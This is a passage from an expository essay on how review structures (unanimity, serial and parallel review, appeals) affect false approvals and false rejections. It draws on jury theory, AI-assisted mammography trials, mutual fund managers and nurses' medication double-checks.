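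Coughlan added mistrials to the model. A juror's vote now matters both when all the others vote to convict and when they all vote to acquit, because in either case a dissenting vote causes a mistrial. Jurors can no longer assume that everyone else saw signs of guilt, so they have less reason to set aside their own doubts. Coughlan finds that sincere voting is then an equilibrium under fairly general conditions, and that unanimity makes errors less likely than any other rule.

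Kojima and Takagi (2010), in *A theory of hung juries and informative voting*, object that jurors at a retrial may know that an earlier jury was hung. They show that if jurors know this, no voting rule will lead all of them to vote according to their own information, unless they are equally accurate about guilty and innocent defendants. The reviewers in the standing example do not meet this condition, because they recognize 90 percent of good items but only 80 percent of bad ones.

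The defense also requires that a split verdict lead to a new review, much as a hung jury leads to a mistrial. In serial review as Sah and Stiglitz define it, a single refusal rejects the item, so the original problem remains. An organization could instead send items with mixed verdicts to a new panel, but Kojima and Takagi's result suggests that it should be careful about what it tells that panel.

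### Talking before the vote

Jurors also talk to one another, and *Deliberative Voting* points out that most of the earlier strategic models left this out. In Coughlan's second extension, the jurors take a secret, nonbinding straw poll, learn the totals, and then cast their real votes. If all the jurors would draw the same conclusion from the same evidence, nobody gains by misreporting in the straw poll, and the final vote is unanimous under any rule. The unanimous panel of seven would then approve an item whenever at least five members had a favorable impression. It would make 0.2 false approvals and 24 false rejections, the same as under the five-of-seven rule.

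A straw poll no longer works if members know that they have different standards. Austen-Smith and Feddersen (2005), in *Deliberation, Preference Uncertainty and Voting Rules*, give the example of three jurors who each hold one piece of evidence. Two are cautious and would convict only if all three pieces pointed to guilt. The third would convict if any one piece did. Suppose conviction must be unanimous and the third juror's evidence points to innocence. What the third juror reports affects the verdict only if both of the others have evidence of guilt, and in that case the third juror wants a conviction. The third juror therefore reports evidence of guilt, so the cautious jurors cannot trust the straw poll.

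Under majority rule, jurors who are unsure of one another's standards can become willing to report their evidence honestly again. A lenient juror who falsely reports evidence of guilt might persuade two cautious colleagues to convict when the lenient juror wants a conviction. But if the other two are also lenient and have evidence of innocence, the lie could lead them to convict a defendant whom all three would have acquitted had the reports been honest, and the first juror's vote alone would not stop them. If each piece of evidence is right 80 percent of the time, the model implies that everyone will report honestly as long as each juror puts the chance that any other juror is cautious between about 36 and 64 percent.

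Under unanimity, a juror can exaggerate the case for guilt without this risk, because the juror can still block the conviction in the final vote. Austen-Smith and Feddersen prove that full honesty under unanimity requires everyone to know that all share the same standards. *Judging the jury vote* (Chen, 2002) had already reported Feddersen as saying that unanimity does not seem to encourage discussion as well as some people had believed.

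The veto matters less under non-unanimous rules. *Deliberative Voting* finds that, in a wide range of settings, discussion makes all of these rules equivalent in the outcomes they can produce, though a particular committee may not reach the better ones. Deimen, Ketelaar and Le Quement (2013), in *Consistency and Communication in Committees*, are more hopeful than Coughlan about members with different standards. In their model, which accounts for how consistent the evidence is, members can often share all their information honestly and then vote sincerely, even though they may still disagree after hearing it all.

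Austen-Smith and Feddersen conclude that asking committee members to declare their biases before a discussion removes the uncertainty that gave them a reason to be honest about the evidence, even though declaring biases seems like good practice.

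## Controlled experiments with mock juries and breast-cancer screening

In theory, jurors who must be unanimous have reason to vote for conviction even when their own evidence points to innocence. *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules* (Guarnaschelli, McKelvey and Palfrey, 2000) tested whether people do this. Each member of a laboratory jury privately saw a coloured ball from one of two jars, one standing for guilt and the other for innocence. Each jar held mostly one colour but some of the other, so a ball was useful but imperfect evidence. The group then voted on which jar the balls came from. The experimenters varied the size of the group (three or six), the votes needed to convict (a majority or all) and whether the group took a straw poll first.

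After a real trial, nobody can be sure that the verdict was right or what each juror privately believed. In the laboratory, the experimenters know which jar the balls came from and which ball each subject saw, so they can count the wrong verdicts and the votes subjects cast against their own evidence.

### Voting against one's own evidence

Suppose guilt and innocence are equally likely, both wrong verdicts are equally bad, and each ball points the right way 70 percent of the time. In Feddersen and Pesendorfer's equilibrium under unanimity, a juror whose ball points to innocence should vote to convict 31 percent of the time in a group of three and 65 percent of the time in a group of six. Under majority rule with three jurors, everyone should vote according to their ball.

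The subjects behaved roughly this way. Under unanimity, a large fraction voted to convict even though the ball they had drawn pointed to innocence. Guarnaschelli and colleagues interpreted this as a deliberate bias to offset the strict rule.

The verdicts fitted the theory less well. Feddersen and Pesendorfer had warned that unanimity could lead to more wrongful convictions than majority rule, but the laboratory juries produced fewer under unanimity. Groups of six test the warning better than groups of three, because with three jurors and the figures above, the theory also predicts fewer wrongful convictions under unanimity, 14 percent against 22 percent. With six jurors, it predicts 19 percent under unanimity and only 7 percent if four votes are enough to convict.

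Guarnaschelli and colleagues used a model called quantal response equilibrium to explain both findings. In this model, people usually choose the better option but sometimes slip, and they slip less often when a mistake would reduce their payoff more. The last two rows of the table show why slips matter so much, using a cruder calculation. They keep the intended votes of the rows above but assume that one vote in five is the opposite of what the juror intended.

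| Six jurors | Innocent defendants convicted | Guilty defendants acquitted |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimity, sincere votes | 0.1% | 88% |
| Unanimity, strategic votes | 19% | 48% |
| Four of six, sincere votes | 7% | 26% |
| Unanimity, strategic votes with slips | 8% | 84% |
| Four of six, sincere votes with slips | 15% | 41% |

When conviction requires a unanimous vote, a single careless vote to acquit is enough to acquit the defendant, so careless voting reduces convictions of the innocent but also acquits most of the guilty. When four of six votes are enough to convict, careless voting increases both wrongful convictions and wrongful acquittals. With enough careless votes, the unanimity rule again convicts fewer innocent people than the four-of-six rule, as it did in the laboratory.

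If we treat conviction as approval, the experiment suggests that a veto reduces false approvals even when many reviewers vote against their own impressions. But the subjects had an easier task than most reviewers, because they shared one goal and each had a single ball as a clue. A reviewer who doesn't know how often colleagues make mistakes has more trouble judging how much to rely on their approval.

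Reviewers in a chain also give their verdicts in turn. A later experiment, *An Experimental Study of Strategic Voting and Accuracy of Verdicts* (Anderson, Holt and colleagues, 2022), compared jurors who vote in turn with jurors who vote simultaneously.

### Double reading and the all-clear

Breast-cancer screening provides evidence from real decisions. European guidelines recommend that two readers examine every mammogram, an X-ray image of the breast. According to *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias*, several countries struggle to keep this up because experienced breast radiologists are scarce. The shortage has led researchers to test other arrangements on tens of thousands of women.

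In breast-cancer screening, approval means giving a woman the all-clear, so a missed cancer is a false approval and recalling a healthy woman for further tests is a false rejection. A program that recalls a woman whenever either reader is worried uses a serial rule, because she gets the all-clear only if both readers approve. This rule can easily be mistaken for a parallel one, since one worried reader is enough to trigger a recall.

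Many programs do not let one reader who suspects cancer decide alone. Under arbitration, a third radiologist reads only the scans on which the first two disagree and makes the decision, as in the labor-saving version of the two-of-three committee described earlier. Other programs hold a consensus discussion. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* describes the practice in Germany, where two radiologists read each scan independently and a consensus conference or arbitration may follow.

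At Capio Sankt Göran Hospital in Stockholm, a woman gets the all-clear if both readers find her scan normal. If at least one finds it abnormal, two radiologists, who need not be the original readers, examine and discuss it together, then decide whether to recall her. They can clear her even if both readers flagged the scan. A single reader's refusal to clear a woman therefore leads to a second review, much like an appeal, but doesn't determine the final decision.

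### Three readings of the same women

Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence for breast cancer detection in screening mammography in Sweden*, added a commercial AI system from Lunit to this procedure as a third reader. Their study, ScreenTrustCAD, covered 55,581 women aged 40 to 74 who came for screening between April 2021 and June 2022. Two radiologists and the AI read each scan independently. If any of the three flagged a scan, it went to a discussion.

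All three readings were on record, so the researchers could work out what would have happened with fewer readers. For two radiologists, for example, they ignored every scan that only the AI had flagged. For one radiologist and the AI, they always used the first radiologist's reading. The table gives the number of women at each stage.

| First readers | Sent to discussion | Recalled | Recalled, no cancer found | Cancers found |
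|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two radiologists | 4,104 | 1,629 | 1,379 | 250 |
| One radiologist and AI | 4,972 | 1,556 | 1,295 | 261 |
| AI alone | 3,162 | 861 | 615 | 246 |
| Two radiologists and AI | 6,002 | 1,716 | 1,447 | 269 |

Adding the AI to two radiologists had the effect expected of another reviewer in series. The hospital found 19 more cancers and recalled 68 more healthy women, or about 3.6 needless recalls for each additional cancer. Any program that considers a missed cancer more than 3.6 times as bad as a needless recall should accept that tradeoff. The larger burden is on the radiologists' time, since each additional cancer took about 100 additional discussions.

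Replacing one of the two radiologists with the AI found 11 more cancers and led to 84 fewer needless recalls. For every 100,000 women, it would save 100,000 readings by radiologists and add 1,562 discussions. The number of first readers and the rule for combining their judgments stayed the same, so the gain must come from the replacement reader or from how the discussion handled the cases the AI flagged.

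Detection rose by 4 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 0 to 9 percent. Dembrower and colleagues had designed the study mainly to show that the new combination was not clearly worse. They would accept a loss of up to 15 percent, because an earlier study had found a gap of that size between the most and the least sensitive quarters of radiologists.

AI alone found 4 fewer cancers than two radiologists and led to 764 fewer needless recalls. The difference in cancers is too small to measure reliably, and its confidence interval runs from 7 percent fewer with AI alone to 4 percent more. If the figures are taken at face value, a program should prefer two radiologists only if it considers one missed cancer worse than 191 needless recalls.

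The discussion also makes this row hard to interpret. The radiologists in it could see the AI's score and its markings on the image, and they knew when two colleagues had already found nothing suspicious. Dembrower and colleagues think this knowledge made them more likely to clear women whom only the AI had flagged, so that the study understates how many cancers the AI can find. It probably also makes the AI's recall figures look better. If no radiologist had read the scans first, those in the discussion would have had less reason to dismiss the AI's flags and might have recalled more healthy women.

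*Human-AI Interaction in the ScreenTrustCAD Trial*, a follow-up by Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues, found that among women recalled after the discussion, those flagged by the AI had cancer more often than those flagged by a radiologist. The AI may be more accurate. But if women flagged by the AI were recalled only when the signs were strong, those recalled would have cancer more often even if the AI were no more accurate.

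The AI's cutoff also affected the results. The researchers set it in advance with older images from two Stockholm hospitals, aiming for one radiologist and the AI to find 2 percent more cancers than two radiologists would. The actual gain was larger, and they warn that a hospital may have to recalibrate the system repeatedly to keep its error rates at the intended levels.

ScreenTrustCAD is a paired study: it compared the arrangements on the same women instead of randomizing them, so no arrangement could do better by getting easier cases. But every woman's care depended on all three readings. If only the AI flagged a woman's cancer and she was recalled after the discussion, doctors treated it, so the study can't show when it would have been found under two radiologists. The study also can't measure the share of all cancers that each arrangement caught, because women whom every reader cleared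 had no biopsy.

### Sorting women between one reader and two

To compare what happens to women after an all-clear, researchers have to assign different women to different reading arrangements. The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial randomly assigned 105,934 women at four screening sites in southwest Sweden to standard double reading or to screening with AI support.

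The AI gave each scan in the second group a risk score from 1 to 10. According to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*, one radiologist read the scans that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. Only the riskiest scans therefore still went through serial review. At least one radiologist read every scan, so the AI could not clear anyone by itself.

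The software also marked suspicious findings in the images for the radiologists, according to Lund University. MASAI therefore changed both the number of readers and what they saw, so it can't show how much either change contributed. A screening program that used only the sorting or only the markings might not get the same results.

In *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, Lång, Josefsson and colleagues (2023) first checked whether the new procedure was safe, using data from the first 80,033 women. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, gives the detection rates as 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.1 without, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The recall rate was 2.2 percent with AI support and 2.0 percent without, and the false-alarm rate was 1.5 percent in both groups.

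*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (2025) reports a clearer difference in the full group. Screening with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under double reading. Radiologists did 44 percent less reading, according to *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper by an expert panel.

The trial's main outcome, interval cancer, took longer to measure. An interval cancer is one that doctors diagnose after a woman gets the all-clear and before her next screening is due, or within two years if she has no further screening. It is the closest available measure of a false approval, but an imperfect one because some of these tumours may have been absent or invisible when the woman was scanned. Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026) reported the results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing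 AI-supported mammography screening*, and ecancer's *AI supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* gives the underlying counts.

| | AI-supported screening | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Share of these cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
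| Healthy women recalled | 1.5% | 1.4% |

The rate of interval cancers was 12 percent lower with AI support, but the 95 percent confidence interval runs from 35 percent lower to 18 percent higher. The researchers had decided in advance to call the new procedure non-inferior if they could rule out a 20 percent increase, and they narrowly could. ecancer reports that AI support reduces later diagnoses by 12 percent, which is more than the trial established. Gommers and colleagues, quoted in Diagnostic Imaging (2026), say the study was not large enough to show superiority on this measure.

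The interval cancers in the AI group also looked less dangerous. Of these, 75 were invasive, compared with 89 in the control group, and 38 had reached at least the second of the four standard size categories, compared with 48. Gommers and colleagues present these comparisons as descriptive only.

Sensitivity, the share of cancers found at screening, did rise by a statistically significant amount. This is good evidence that the new procedure finds more cancers, but weaker evidence that it prevents harm. Screening with AI support found 76 more cancers than double reading, but only 11 fewer appeared in the following two years. The other 65 might have been found at a later screening, in which case the women were diagnosed earlier. Some might never have caused trouble, and finding those would raise sensitivity while exposing women to treatment they did not need.

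In its position paper, the expert panel says that most of the additional cancers were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes, and takes this as a sign of real benefit. Encouragingly, Gommers and colleagues found that sensitivity rose for invasive cancers but not for in-situ ones, which have not grown into the surrounding tissue. Following both groups through later screenings would be a stronger test. If AI support mostly brings diagnoses forward, the total number of cancers found in the double-reading group should gradually catch up.

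MASAI used one AI system and one type of mammography machine in a single country, and most of its radiologists were experienced. The Straits Times' *AI screening helps catch aggressive breast cancers earlier, Swedish trial finds* mentions these limits and quotes Gommers as saying the study does not support replacing health professionals with AI. Less experienced readers might gain more from the markings, but they might also miss more when reading alone.

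In January 2026, MASAI became the first randomized trial of AI-supported mammography screening to report results on interval cancers, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, cuts workload*. The position paper cites non-randomized studies in which detection rose by 17 and 18 percent. Detection also rose in MASAI, but the groups compared in the non-randomized studies may have differed in their women or radiologists as well as in the use of AI.

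A much larger trial began in England in November 2026. CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026) reports that it will involve nearly 700,000 women over three years, and The Citizen's article of the same title (2026) reports that it will run at 30 sites. With more than six times as many women as MASAI, it could measure a 12 percent difference in interval cancers much more precisely, if it follows women for long enough after screening.

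### Cancers that every reader misses

The screening data can also be used to check whether readers make mistakes independently. In ScreenTrustCAD, at least one radiologist flagged 3,854 women who turned out to have no diagnosed cancer, and the AI flagged 2,916 such women. The total for all three readers implies that 1,037 women were in both groups. If the radiologists' and the AI's false alarms had been unrelated, the overlap would have been about 200. These false rejections overlap about five times as often as chance would produce because some healthy breasts look suspicious to both radiologists and software.

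A similar calculation for cancers shows how misleading the assumption of independence can be. The AI flagged 227 of the 250 cancers that the two radiologists found, missing about 9 percent. It also found 19 cancers that both radiologists had missed. If the AI's misses were independent of the radiologists', it would also have missed about 9 percent of the cancers they missed. The radiologists would then have missed about 21 cancers in all, and all three readers would have missed only about 2.

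The actual number is probably far higher. In MASAI, 1.76 per 1,000 women had interval cancers after standard double reading. At that rate, a group the size of ScreenTrustCAD's would have about 98. The two programs differ, and a tumour too small to see at screening is not really a reader's mistake. But such a tumour has the same effect on the woman and the program as the shared blind spot described earlier, because more readers of the same image would not find it.

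Norwegian data suggest the same. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compares an older version of the software used in MASAI with a newer one, using cancers whose outcomes were already on record. The newer version gave its highest risk score to 93.5 percent of the cancers found at screening, but to only 44.5 percent of interval cancers. If the AI's ability to spot a cancer were independent of the radiologists', the two shares would be about equal. The software could still help a program find some interval cancers, since it gave nearly half of them its top score, and *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* reports that double reading in Germany caught only about 70 to 72 percent of cancers between 2011 and 2016. But the older version had given its highest score to 87.1 percent of the cancers found at screening and 45.0 percent of interval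 cancers, so the newer one improved only on cancers that radiologists were already finding.

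## Records of mutual funds and medication checks

Testing Sah and Stiglitz's predictions in a working organization requires knowing how it decides, what it rejected, and how the rejected items would have turned out. Few organizations keep such records. American mutual funds, which pool investors' money to buy stocks and other securities, come close because they must disclose their holdings every quarter and stock prices are public. Csaszar (2012), in *Organizational Structure as a Determinant of Performance*, used data on these funds for what he calls the first large-sample test of the model.

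### Scoring the funds' mistakes

The research firm Morningstar publishes descriptions of how funds are run. Csaszar used these to identify 324 stock funds with a single manager, 233 whose managers must all agree on a purchase (the serial rule), and 52 whose managers each buy stocks on their own (the parallel rule).

Csaszar and an assistant classified the funds separately and agreed on 96 percent of them. But when Morningstar named several managers without explaining how they worked together, he assumed they decided unanimously. He also dropped the few funds with an intermediate approval threshold, so the study can't show how a two-of-three rule performs.

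The 609 funds made 153,457 purchases between late 2004 and early 2007. For each fund and quarter, Csaszar listed the stocks that the fund had held at some point in the last seven quarters and treated them as the ones it could have bought. He counted a stock as good if its return in the following quarter was at least the average for the list. Buying a bad stock was a false approval, and failing to buy a good one was a false rejection.

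Simply adding up these mistakes would be unfair to funds that buy many stocks or choose from a poor list. Csaszar therefore compared each fund with 100,000 random portfolios of the same number of stocks from the same list. In his example, a fund chooses from six stocks that later return −5, −2, −1, 1, 3 and 4 percent, and it buys the ones that return −2, −1 and 4. Its bad purchases lose 3 points, and the good stocks it misses gain 4. Three stocks picked at random would, on average, lose 4 points and miss gains of 4, so the fund is better than chance at avoiding losses but no better at finding gains.

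The scores below are in standard deviations. Zero is what random picking would produce, and a higher score means more error.

| How the fund decides | Stocks bought per quarter | False rejection score | False approval score |
|---|---|---|---|
| All managers must agree | 15.9 | −0.12 | 0.10 |
| One manager | 15.3 | −0.17 | 0.15 |
| Each manager decides alone | 26.1 | −0.28 | 0.28 |

As the model predicts, funds with separate managers bought more stocks, missed fewer good ones and made more bad purchases than unanimous funds, and all three differences were statistically significant. Csaszar says that separate managers bought 30 to 50 percent more stocks, but the averages in the table imply 64 percent. Also as predicted, single-manager funds fell between the other two groups on both errors, but they did not differ significantly from unanimous funds.

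Structure alone explains less than 1 percent of the variation among funds in either error score. Csaszar argues that mutual funds are a demanding test, because stock returns are so hard to predict that one might expect structure to have no effect.

His scores also measure something slightly different from the errors the model predicts. In the model, parallel review makes more false approvals largely because it approves more items, but Csaszar removed this effect by comparing each fund with random portfolios of the same size. If a fund buys 16 stocks, having more bad ones means having fewer good ones, so simple counts of the two errors would rise together. The two scores can move in opposite directions mainly because they also reflect the size of gains and losses. Funds with separate managers apparently bought stocks with bigger swings both ways. Unanimity might produce this difference by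 screening out risky stocks that divide the managers, but separate managers might simply prefer risky stocks.

Csaszar estimates from a simulation that lowering the false rejection score by 0.15 would raise a 10 percent annual return to 11.3 percent. But the false approval and false rejection scores add up to about zero for every structure, so none did better overall than picking stocks at random. Csaszar suggests this may be why single managers, the cheapest option, are the most common.

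### Funds that choose their own structure

Csaszar observed funds' structures rather than assigning them. According to *Team Management and Mutual Funds*, fund companies choose a structure strategically, usually for all their funds at once. A company that wants a broad portfolio might hire several managers and let each fill part of it. In one fund Csaszar describes, three firms each select ten stocks, and in another, five advisers each pick between eight and 15. These funds may buy more stocks because of their managers' instructions, rather than because one manager can approve a stock that another rejects. Their managers resemble Sah's investment managers, who each control part of a fortune, at least as much as they resemble Sah and Stiglitz's parallel reviewers.

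Csaszar gives several reasons to think that structure itself affects errors. He controlled for each fund's size, risk and investment category, and for the size of its parent company. He also argues that managers have no reason to prefer one error to the other, because missing a dollar of gains costs a fund as much as losing a dollar. His best evidence is that structure affected errors in buying but not in selling. Fund managers told him that they deliberate over purchases but sell semi-automatically. Most hidden differences between funds should affect both decisions, though instructions about how many stocks to buy could affect purchases alone.

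Comparing the same funds before and after they switched structure would be more convincing, but only about 0.8 percent of funds switch in a year. The study therefore shows that funds using the two rules differ in the predicted directions, but not how much a fund would change if it switched.

Institutional Investor's *Mutual Fund Teams That Are More Democratic Outperform Their Autocratic Peers* describes a later study by Patel, Sarkissian and Xia in which horizontally structured teams outperformed those with more centralized power. This does not necessarily contradict Csaszar's finding of equal overall performance. The two studies may be comparing different things, because a team of equals can decide unanimously or let each member act alone.

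### Two nurses and one dose

In many hospitals, a second nurse must check certain medicines before a patient receives them. This is serial review, because the patient gets the dose only if both nurses accept it. A false approval gives the patient a wrong dose, and a false rejection withholds a correct one. Westbrook (2026), in *Outdated, overused and ineffective*, traces the practice to American hospitals in the 1960s, which borrowed the idea of redundancy from engineering. She says the practice spread worldwide without strong evidence that it worked.

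In *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors*, Koyama, Maddox and colleagues (2019) reviewed 13 studies and found insufficient evidence that double-checking reduces errors or harm. Only three studies were of good quality. One found fewer errors with double-checking, one found no significant difference, and one measured only how often nurses followed the policy. None of the 13 measured harm to patients.

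Insufficient evidence does not show that the checks fail. The good-quality study that found no significant difference was a simulation with only 43 pairs of nurses. A third of the double-checking pairs noticed a planted dose error, compared with 9 percent of the others, a large benefit if real. The Institute for Safe Medication Practices accepted that high-quality studies were lacking, but its *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn’t Dissuade Providers From Using Them* argues that hospitals should continue to use independent checks judiciously.

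In 2016, trained observers for a study by Westbrook and her colleagues followed 298 nurses at a children's hospital in Sydney as they gave 5,140 doses to 1,523 children. The observers recorded each dose and how the nurses checked it. A reviewer compared each dose with the patient's chart without knowing whether it had received a second check. Any departure from the prescription, the manufacturer's instructions or hospital policy counted as an error, except for departures in timing.

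Hospital policy required a second nurse to check 3,563 of the doses independently, with neither nurse telling the other what to expect. Only 36 doses, or 1 percent, were checked this way. For 92.5 percent, one nurse primed the other, for example by naming the drug, and for the remaining 6.5 percent the second check was incomplete or missing. Priming makes the nurses' mistakes more likely to coincide, much as seeing an earlier verdict does.

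Where policy required a double check, nurses made 72 errors per 100 doses with one and 71 without. After adjusting for differences between patients, nurses and circumstances, the odds of an error were 11 percent lower with a double check, but the 95 percent confidence interval ran from 35 percent lower to 21 percent higher. Westbrook says that recent large studies confirm that double-checking, as nurses actually do it, has no safety benefit. That claim is too strong, because the interval does not rule out a benefit. The comparison also relies on only 231 doses without a full double check, and nurses may have skipped the check when they thought an error was unlikely.

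Error rates were lower with a second check when the check was optional. Nurses chose to double-check 416 of 1,577 such doses, and they made 29 errors per 100 doses with a second check and 37 without. The adjusted odds of an error were 29 percent lower with a check, a statistically significant difference, although nearly all of these checks were primed too. As with the mutual funds, the people in the study chose the arrangement. Nurses may know when they need help, but they were also less likely to ask for a check while doing two things at once, so the optional checks may have gone to doses that already had their full attention.

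### Independent checks in a simulation

The hospital observations could not show whether independent checks work, because nurses so rarely checked independently. Westbrook, McMullan and colleagues (2026), in *Is independent double checking superior to single checking*, tested this with 82 nurses from two children's hospitals. In each of 41 simulations with planted errors, two nurses gave medicines, sometimes checking alone and sometimes checking independently in a pair, with the order of the two conditions randomized.

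The table compares the share of errors caught with the share that two checkers would catch if their misses were independent. For example, if one nurse misses 33.7 percent of errors, two would both miss 11.4 percent. The calculation assumes that both nurses in a pair are equally likely to miss an error.

| Nurses | Single check | Two checks, predicted | Two checks, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 66.3% | 88.6% | 77.7% |
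| Five or more years' experience | 63.2% | 86.5% | 82.5% |
| Less than five years' experience | 73.0% | 92.7% | 67.0% |

The second check produced about half of the predicted improvement. Experienced nurses came close to the prediction, while early-career nurses did not benefit. Some errors may be hard for everyone to spot, but Westbrook and colleagues also found evidence of social loafing, or making less effort on a shared task. Early-career nurses caught 26 percent more errors when checking alone than when checking first in a pair. In her later article, Westbrook writes that nurses were 10 percent less likely to detect errors when working in pairs. This presumably refers to individual nurses, because the pairs together caught more errors than nurses working alone.

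Sah and Stiglitz's reviewers also respond to knowing that someone else will check their work, but they do so by lowering their cutoff, which lets through more good items as well as more bad ones. Reduced effort by a nurse has no such benefit. A detection rate alone can't show whether nurses lowered their cutoff or made less effort. Researchers would also need to know how often nurses questioned correct doses.

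Checks are also hard to make independent on a real ward. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, found that nurses were less likely to follow the rules when they faced interruptions, heavy workloads, crowded medication rooms or had no second nurse available. They point out that a record that a double check was completed does not show that the second nurse checked independently. In the simulation, independent checking also added about five minutes for each set of medicines.

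Some hospitals are considering fewer checks instead. Westbrook cites a 2024 study in which Leah Konwinski and colleagues examined an American children's intensive care unit that stopped requiring double checks for high-risk medicines. They found no increase in errors, deaths or length of stay among 4,417 children over 40 months. This is reassuring, but a comparison over time can miss a small increase in rare disasters, and improvements with other causes can look like effects of the change. A five-year British research program that began in January 2025 may provide stronger evidence. Its researchers plan to develop a safe single check and test it in a trial in which groups adopt the new procedure at different times (Halligan, 2025).

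### Mistakes that leave no trace

Most organizations learn about false approvals because the items they accept later fail. A bad loan goes unpaid, or a wrong dose makes a patient ill. But if a bank refuses a good borrower, it receives no payments that would reveal its mistake, so its records don't show how many of the applicants it refused would have repaid.

This makes additional vetoes look better than they are. In the standing example with c at 5, adding a second reviewer in series cuts the harm from false approvals from 50 units to 10, and the organization can see this improvement in its records. But the extra false rejections raise the total harm from 145 units to 190.5. The only sign of this increase in the records is a rise in refusals from 135 to about 228, which may look like evidence of careful work.

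The same gap makes it hard to judge how well reviewers catch bad items. An organization that finds 10 bad items among those it accepted does not know whether its reviewers stopped 40 others or only two. It therefore can't calculate p2, let alone p1.

Csaszar largely avoids this problem because a stock has a public price whether or not a fund buys it. He could therefore measure the gains a fund missed as easily as the losses it suffered. One fund's decision also has little effect on a stock's return, whereas a start-up that an investor turns down may fail for lack of money. But Csaszar had to infer which stocks a fund had turned down, and some of those he counts as false rejections may be stocks that nobody at the fund considered that quarter.

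He notes that venture capital firms, for example, typically leave no record of the companies they turned down. In research and development, he suggests measuring a patent's worth by the citations it received after a firm had the chance to buy it. Where mistakes are not too dangerous, an organization could also accept a small random sample of the items its reviewers rejected and see how they turn out.

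The medication observations have the same problem. Comparing doses with charts revealed errors that nobody had reported, but the observers recorded only doses that patients received. If a second nurse wrongly stopped a correct dose and the nurses gave it later, it would have counted as error-free, because the study excluded errors of timing. Westbrook says that searching for a second nurse can delay pain relief and antibiotics. An error count omits this harm and the second nurse's time, which averaged 6.4 minutes per check, or about 107 hours per 1,000 doses.

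Even false approvals can stay hidden unless someone looks carefully. *Oncology nurses' beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications* cites an older trial that found 2.12 errors per 1,000 doses with double checks and 2.98 with single checks. That trial relied on charts and incident reports. The Sydney observers counted hundreds of times as many errors, though they used a broad definition and watched different patients receive different drugs.

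Reported errors can also rise because staff notice or report more of them. *Medical error in neonatal units*, a survey of 89 Italian units, found that units where a second nurse checked the preparation of only high-risk drugs had six times the odds of reporting at least five errors a year, compared with units that double-checked all drugs. If this difference arose because checking more drugs prevents errors, units with no second check should have reported the most errors, but their odds were not significantly different from those of units that checked everything.

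## Appeals that reopen rejections but not approvals

Organizations seldom learn which of their rejections were mistakes, but rejected applicants often have a good idea of whether theirs was, and an appeal lets them ask for a second review. Approved applicants have no reason to appeal, so most systems reopen only rejections. An appeal stage is therefore parallel review for rejected items whose applicants ask for it, and it cannot reverse the first reviewer's false approvals.

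In the standing example, the first reviewer refuses 95 good items and 40 bad ones. Suppose half of the wrongly refused applicants and a fifth of the rightly refused ones appeal to a second reviewer, who is equally accurate and judges independently. The second reviewer receives about 56 appeals and approves about 43 good items and 1.6 bad ones. The table compares this with other patterns of appeal.

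| Who appeals | Appeals | Good items restored | Bad items admitted | Appeals that succeed | Total harm at c = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 0 | 0 | – | 295 |
| Half of the wrongly refused, a fifth of the rightly refused | 55.5 | 43 | 1.6 | 80% | 284 |
| Everyone | 135 | 85.5 | 8 | 69% | 369.5 |
| All of the wrongly refused, nobody else | 95 | 85.5 | 0 | 90% | 209.5 |
| A tenth of the wrongly refused, half of the rightly refused | 29.5 | 9 | 4 | 43% | 366 |

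If everyone appeals, the result is the same as two reviewers in parallel, which is worthwhile only if c is below 10.7. In the second row, applicants with good items are two and a half times as likely to appeal as other applicants, so appeals are worthwhile if c is below about 26.7. At c = 20, an organization should therefore allow these appeals but not automatically review every refusal again.

### Why the overturn rate misleads

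The share of appeals that succeed, or overturn rate, depends on who appeals, so it is a mistake to use it as a measure of how badly the first stage performs, as people often do. In every row of the table, the first reviewer is the same and about 70 percent of the refusals are wrong, but the overturn rate ranges from 43 to 90 percent.

The overturn rate also depends on the second reviewer. A second reviewer who granted every appeal would overturn 100 percent of the refusals, however good the first reviewer was. The overturn rate also gives no information about the 10 false approvals, because nobody appealed them.

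### What the parties know

The economist Steven Shavell gave the standard defense of appeals in *The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction* (1995). He argues that the parties to a case have information about whether the court made a mistake, and that a right of appeal puts this information to use. Appeals also take few resources, because the higher court hears only some cases. He therefore concludes that a society may do better to add appeals than to improve its trials, and that it makes sense for the disappointed party, rather than the higher court, to decide which cases to reopen.

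The standing example shows how large the gain can be. If all the wrongly refused applicants appealed and nobody else did, one reviewer with appeals would cause 209.5 units of harm at c = 20, compared with 220.5 for two reviewers in series, and would require 95 extra reviews instead of 865.

To get close to this result, appealing has to cost something. An applicant with a good item wins on appeal 90 percent of the time, and one with a bad item 20 percent of the time. If approval is worth the same to both, a fee between 20 and 90 percent of that value would deter the second applicant but not the first. But this works only if applicants know whether their items are good. An inventor who wrongly believes in a worthless idea will pay the fee. A fraudster may pay it too, if approval is worth more to them than to an honest applicant. A fee also shuts out people who can't afford it.

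In *A Comment on "The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction"*, Edward Schwartz questions the claim that only legitimate appeals reach the higher court. One difficulty is that the appeals judge in Shavell's model considers only what happened at trial and infers nothing from the decision to appeal. If only wronged parties appealed, a judge who realized this would side with all of them, and people with bad cases would then start appealing too.

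### Reviewers who want to avoid appeals

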